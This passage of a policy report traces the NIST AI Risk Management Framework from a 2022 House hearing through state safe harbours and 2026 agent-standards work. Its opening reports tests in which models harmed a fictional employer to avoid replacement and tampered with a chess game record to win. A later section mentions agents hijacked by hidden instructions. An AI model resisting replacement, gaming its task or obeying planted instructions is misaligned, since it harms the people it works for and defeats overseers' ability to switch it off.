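Tests had also found models pursuing goals in ways their developers did not want. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes harmed a fictional employer when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few options. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) described a simpler case, in which some models told to beat a strong chess program tampered with the record of the game instead of trying to win fairly.

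The chess result is better evidence of reckless pursuit of an assigned task than of a survival instinct. Both findings matter for the framework because its Manage function relies on an organisation's ability to switch a system off. No subcategory in the second draft covers testing whether a system would interfere with being switched off.

### Artists' work and intellectual property

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat who also served on the House subcommittee for intellectual property, raised the concern that online services were already using art, books and music to train AI. She said that artists, whom nobody had consulted or paid, would have to compete with images in their own style from systems trained on their work. She asked whether the issue was on NIST's "radar screen".

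Tabassi called it a serious problem and said NIST had received comments about it and would discuss it for future drafts. The second draft had mentioned intellectual property only as something an attacker might steal from an AI system's owner. Version 1.0 mentioned in three places that the owner might infringe someone else's rights.

| Subject | Second draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: policies on third parties | Risks associated with third parties | Adds infringement of a third party's intellectual property or other rights |
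| Map: risks from components | Third-party technology risks | Adds legal risks, including infringement |
| Training data | Records of its origin can help transparency and accountability | Adds that copyright may apply and that developers should follow intellectual property law |

The timing does not show that Ross caused the change, since NIST had already received written comments on the subject. The new wording attracted attention immediately. Bloomberg Law's *New AI Framework Offers Guide on Bias, IP, Data Privacy Risks* (2023), published on the day of the release, mentions infringement alongside bias in its first sentence.

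The change addressed only part of Ross's complaint. Developers who follow the law may still owe artists nothing, because copyright does not generally protect a style and US courts had still not settled by late 2026 whether training on protected work is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without permission. NIST also advised organisations to consider the need to protect proprietary information when they make systems more transparent, and that information may include what an artist needs to find out whether a model was trained on her paintings.

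### The Generative AI Profile

NIST returned to these systems after President Biden ordered it to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and other content. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is a *profile*, meaning that it applies the framework's functions to one technology. NIST named 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

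- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or false statements made confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias and overly uniform output
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as excessive trust
- misinformation and disinformation
- cyberattacks
- infringement of intellectual property
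- obscene or abusive images
- poorly vetted data and components from suppliers

The profile also suggests more than 200 actions to address them, according to Ilan, Robledo and Curry (2024) in *NIST's New Generative AI Profile*. Most concern the four subjects on which NIST's public working group had concentrated: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and *content provenance* (where a piece of content came from).

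NIST explained that confabulation is a natural result of how language models are designed, because predicting the next word from patterns in training data can produce either true or false sentences. It added that a model can memorise parts of its training data and may infringe copyright by reproducing them. NIST also noted continuing legal debates over content that resembles protected work without strictly copying it, and over imitations of a person's likeness or voice. This came closer to Ross's concern than version 1.0 had, but NIST still left the legal questions open.

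The profile also complicates Foster's contrast between classifiers and agents. NIST warned of *algorithmic monocultures*, in which many organisations use the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, all ten will refuse one reliable borrower in ten billion, but if they use the same model, all ten will refuse one in ten. Even a fixed classifier can therefore cause harm that a test at a single lender would not reveal.

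On Sherman's question, NIST explicitly considered only risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It did not apply this rule strictly, since its section on weapons discusses abilities that it said existing tools lacked. Requiring evidence keeps the guidance practical, but advice on a new danger may come only after systems have begun to show it. NIST promised to add risks in later versions. It also described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, which fits Isbell's answer to Foster.

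### NIST's work on AI agents

By early 2026 NIST was working directly on agents that act for their users. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, shared protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked for information on agent security, with responses due by March 9. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors.

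The request for information covered attackers who hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Aguardic, a software vendor, reported that the request also covered models that pursue "misaligned objectives" even when nobody has tampered with them. This is a more modest version of Sherman's concern about ambition, presented as a security problem that companies can test for.

Smith (2026), in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, reported that NIST was seeking comments until April 2 on a concept paper about applying identity standards to agents. Such controls would let a company give each agent its own credentials, limit what it may open or change, trace its actions and withdraw its access. The company would not have to predict everything the agent might do, a task Foster had thought impossible. But permissions offer less protection when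 an agent misuses access it is allowed to have, for example by sending a misleading message from an authorized email account.

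## Whether a voluntary framework is enough, and what became of it

Don Beyer doubted that the framework could stay voluntary. According to the printed hearing record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he acknowledged the worry about overregulating a young technology. But he asked Tabassi whether it was naive to think "we can make this voluntary indefinitely", because businesses would at some point need to know what the law expected of them. Tabassi replied that organisations would use the framework if they found it valuable. Beyer said the question would eventually come back to Congress because of the dangers.

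### How voluntary guidance can change what companies do

Tabassi expected people who had helped write the framework to be more willing to use it. The Chamber of Commerce had taken part, and it thanked NIST for its work on the second draft in comments dated the day of the hearing (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). But when Lucas asked whether industry would adopt the framework widely or need incentives, Crenshaw called the draft promising and said the Chamber would have to judge the final version.

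Tabassi also said the framework offers a "shared lexicon", which buyers and auditors can use. A hospital's contract could require a vendor to report its screening tool's error rates for each group of patients, and an auditor could check the figures. The vendor would have to meet that requirement even though the framework is voluntary. Credo AI sells software for this kind of work. Singh explained in her written testimony that its "Policy Packs" turn laws, standards and frameworks into specific requirements, and that the software tests a customer's models and data against them.

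Crenshaw said that if a company publicly claims to follow a guideline and does not, government agencies can act and "there is some teeth there". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can pursue companies that deceive consumers. It cannot use this power against a company that makes no claim, and a vague claim is hard to disprove. Almost any company could show that it has "determined" its risk tolerance, as the framework asks. A claim that outside experts test every model before release is much easier to check.

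Lawmakers can also make a voluntary text partly binding by referring to it later. Five days after the hearing, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles with no legal force. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022), Crenshaw objected to some of the Blueprint's recommendations because of what might happen if policymakers turned them into rules.

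### The Chamber's case for waiting

When McNerney asked whether the Chamber would support a US law to regulate AI, Crenshaw said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that NIST should finish its work first. *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* (2022) gives several reasons. AI is changing quickly, and voluntary standards are easier to adapt than regulations. Each industry faces different risks. Existing laws often already apply, so a lender that illegally discriminates is liable whether a person or a model made the decision. Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to manage risk without new rules.

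Congress had already ordered the Commerce Department and the FTC to conduct a review listing the rules and standards for AI and other new technologies, and he asked it to oversee that work. He did not claim that existing law covered everything, but he thought lawmakers should know what was already in place before they filled any gaps.

The Chamber did want a binding law on privacy, if it overrode state laws. Crenshaw cited an estimate that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy $1 trillion. He also argued that companies need sensitive data to test for bias. For instance, a lender that isn't allowed to record applicants' race cannot easily compare its approval rates for Black and white applicants.

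For these reasons he criticised the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee had approved that July but the full House never voted on. He said it would leave too many state rules in place and allow the FTC to bar the collection and use of some data. The Chamber therefore objected to the timing and content of particular rules, and it preferred a single federal law to many state ones.

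The FTC had asked the public whether it should write rules for algorithmic decisions across the whole economy. Crenshaw also wanted the agency to wait until NIST had finished the framework and Congress had decided what policy it wanted. NIST finished four months after the hearing, but Congress had no deadline, so the FTC could have waited indefinitely if it had accepted both conditions.

### Mandatory disclosure

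Singh welcomed NIST's work but urged Congress to go further and require *transparency reporting*, the regular disclosure of how an AI system was built and tested and how it behaves. Her customers saw the value of such reports but were reluctant to publish them. Without common standards, they did not know how their results compared with competitors' or whether outsiders would consider them good or bad.

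Suppose one of ten lenders finds that its model wrongly refuses 8% of reliable white applicants and 11% of reliable Black applicants. If it alone publishes the figures, it will attract criticism for the three-point gap. If all ten have to publish and the typical gap is six points, it will look better than most, and regulators will learn what lenders can achieve. Singh wrote that reporting is the step that leads to "standards that can be enforced".

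A disclosure rule would work this way only if companies measured the same thing. If one lender reported approval rates and another reported error rates, nobody could rank them. Singh therefore wanted rules for particular uses of AI. She also warned that small companies would need more time than multinationals to meet new standards.

She called it a "false premise" that regulation would drive American companies abroad or cause AI to stagnate. As evidence, she said companies repeatedly told her they wanted systems that were safe, fair and compliant. She also cited a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, which found that leaders in responsible AI were nearly three times as likely as other companies to see business benefits from it.

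Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Companies that talk to a seller of compliance software are probably more open to rules than most, and more successful companies may spend more on responsible AI because they have more money. Singh's business would also gain from a reporting requirement. A better argument against the fear that companies would relocate is that Congress can apply a rule to any system used in the United States, wherever the developer is based. A company could then avoid the rule only by giving up American customers.

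Isbell did not expect developers to adopt privacy protections widely until the market or the law made such protections a condition of selling a product. The market can provide that pressure when customers notice a defect and can go elsewhere, but a defendant cannot choose a different risk score from the one a court uses. When Ross asked where people should turn if someone misuses their data, Isbell said that a remedy would not "naturally come from industry" and that the legal system had to provide one.

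### Safety reports on self-driving cars

Crenshaw's main example of a successful voluntary scheme came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The agency invites developers of self-driving vehicles to publish assessments of how they handle safety. More than two dozen had done so, and Crenshaw said the assessments gave the public and the regulator valuable information.

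NHTSA had already decided it needed more than this. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance, and gave them one day to report the most serious ones. It published the first results in June 2022, three months before the hearing. Companies had reported 130 crashes involving self-driving systems and 392 involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned against using these totals to compare companies, because it did not know how many miles each company's vehicles had driven.

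In a voluntary assessment, a developer describes its safety methods and chooses what to include, while the crash order requires it to disclose events that it might prefer to keep private. Crenshaw said that "existing regulatory mechanisms" complemented the voluntary assessments, so the order does not contradict him. But his example was a voluntary scheme alongside a mandatory one, and the AI RMF had no mandatory counterpart.

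A later case showed why the power to punish matters. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The duty to report did not ensure that Cruise would report honestly, but it gave NHTSA grounds to act when the company misled it.

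### China's rules in 2022

Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, asked Tabassi whether China had developed a tool similar to the AI RMF. She mentioned China's ambitious 2017 national AI plan and said that, as far as she knew, the country had nothing similar, though she did not know what it might be doing domestically.

She was right if the question was about a general, voluntary guide to AI risk. But China had already begun to regulate some uses of AI by law. Since March 1, 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms had required companies to tell people when an algorithm was selecting content for them and to let them turn it off. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion also had to register them with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In August 2022 the regulator published a list of 30 registered algorithms, including some from Alibaba,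 Tencent and ByteDance.

Gonzalez described the American approach as "bottoms-up" and led by industry, in contrast to the top-down approach of most countries. The Chinese rules are top-down, and they also serve political ends, since they require companies to promote approved values. Even so, they included a form of the mandatory disclosure that Singh wanted, and members who heard only Tabassi's answer could have concluded that China was behind on AI governance. In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is closer to the AI RMF than the earlier rules.

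### How industry responded to version 1.0

At the time of the hearing, the Chamber was waiting for advice from an AI commission it had set up earlier in 2022. The commission, led by former members of Congress John Delaney, a Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican, had heard 87 witnesses in five field hearings.

The Chamber had created the commission, but the commission's March 2023 report was more favourable to regulation than Crenshaw had been and no longer treated it as something for later. The report warned that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy and could weaken individual rights. It recommended that policymakers set rules in proportion to risk, applying existing laws first and writing new ones where they found gaps. This was still far from Singh's position.

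The Chamber continued to support the framework. In a June 2023 letter to two senators, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) described the promise it made at the launch of version 1.0 to teach small businesses and local chambers how to use the framework. Crenshaw had told the subcommittee that smaller companies usually lack the time and resources to look for such guidance.

Some evidence suggests that large companies used the framework. In its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science & Transportation Leaders on Responsible AI*, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wrote that it had briefed Senate staff on how its members were using the framework to develop and deploy AI. This supports Tabassi's view that companies would adopt something they found useful. But the claim comes from a lobby group with an interest in showing that voluntary guidance works, and "using" the framework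 could mean anything from testing every system for bias to copying its headings into a policy document.

Lucas, who became chairman of the Science Committee when Republicans won the House, was also satisfied with the voluntary approach. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (Lucas, 2023), he praised the framework and called the European Union's approach "particularly prescriptive". He did not want the United States to fall too far behind other countries, but he urged caution about strict regulation until Congress knew what tools and resources it would need.

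### State laws that reward use of the framework

States were the first to give the framework legal weight. Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and corrected the problem itself and otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, while they reconsidered its terms.

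A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026 includes a safe harbour that protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

The Texas safe harbour is probably a weaker incentive than Colorado's defence. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. A lender whose model unintentionally refuses too many reliable Black applicants therefore has less need of protection in Texas. Under Colorado's 2024 text, the same lender could have been liable for failing to take reasonable care.

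Both laws also raise a problem that NIST did not have to solve, because the framework sets no minimum scores. A judge deciding whether a company complied can check whether it assigned responsibility, ran tests and recorded its reasons, but the framework offers little guidance on whether the results were good enough. A safe harbour of this kind rewards careful procedure, which may reduce harm but is not guaranteed to.

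### The revision ordered in 2025

Because both states referred to the latest version, NIST's changes can alter a company's legal position. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directs the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the revised version as "in progress".

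The clearest target is a category under Govern in version 1.0 that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The executive summary's warning that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes may or may not count as a reference to equity, and the check on environmental impact under Measure does not have to concern the climate. Most of the material on misinformation is in the separate Generative AI Profile.

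The instruction does not mention fairness or harmful bias, both of which Congress named in the law that created the framework. NIST could therefore delete its advice on diverse teams, but it could not stop addressing bias altogether without departing from the statute.

The revision also weakens Tabassi's argument about participation. If the White House can have whole subjects removed, the groups that helped write the framework have less reason to think their agreement determines the content. A binding law can change too, but Congress has to vote on the change in public.

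On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves statutes unchanged and for now gives the new term the same meaning as the old one. A simple credit-scoring model that counts as AI under federal law is therefore "super intelligence" in an agency report. NIST updated its topic page the next day, and the page is now called *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026), but it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

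The White House also relied on voluntary guidance for the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. Developers may still follow the framework if officials share it with them. But outsiders cannot put its terms into contracts or check whether a company that claims to follow it does, so it lacks two of the main ways the AI RMF can influence companies.

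### Voluntary and binding proposals in Congress

Members of Congress tried to give the framework more force. In November 2023 Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have required federal agencies to use the framework. This would have given companies that wanted to sell AI to the government a strong reason to follow it too. That month Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which would have required transparency reports on AI systems used in important decisions, much as Singh had proposed. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

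The next Congress considered proposals that were further apart. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025, the same day the committee held a hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). The bill would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations if they explained how they would manage the risks. Later that month, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a federal testing programme before release and fine those who refused at least $1 million a day.

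Congress also had to decide whether states could keep making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the White House that differing state laws were among the most pressing barriers to AI adoption and disproportionately harmed small businesses. The Chamber had made nearly the same complaint about privacy laws in 2022. By late 2026 Congress had still not required private companies to follow the AI RMF.
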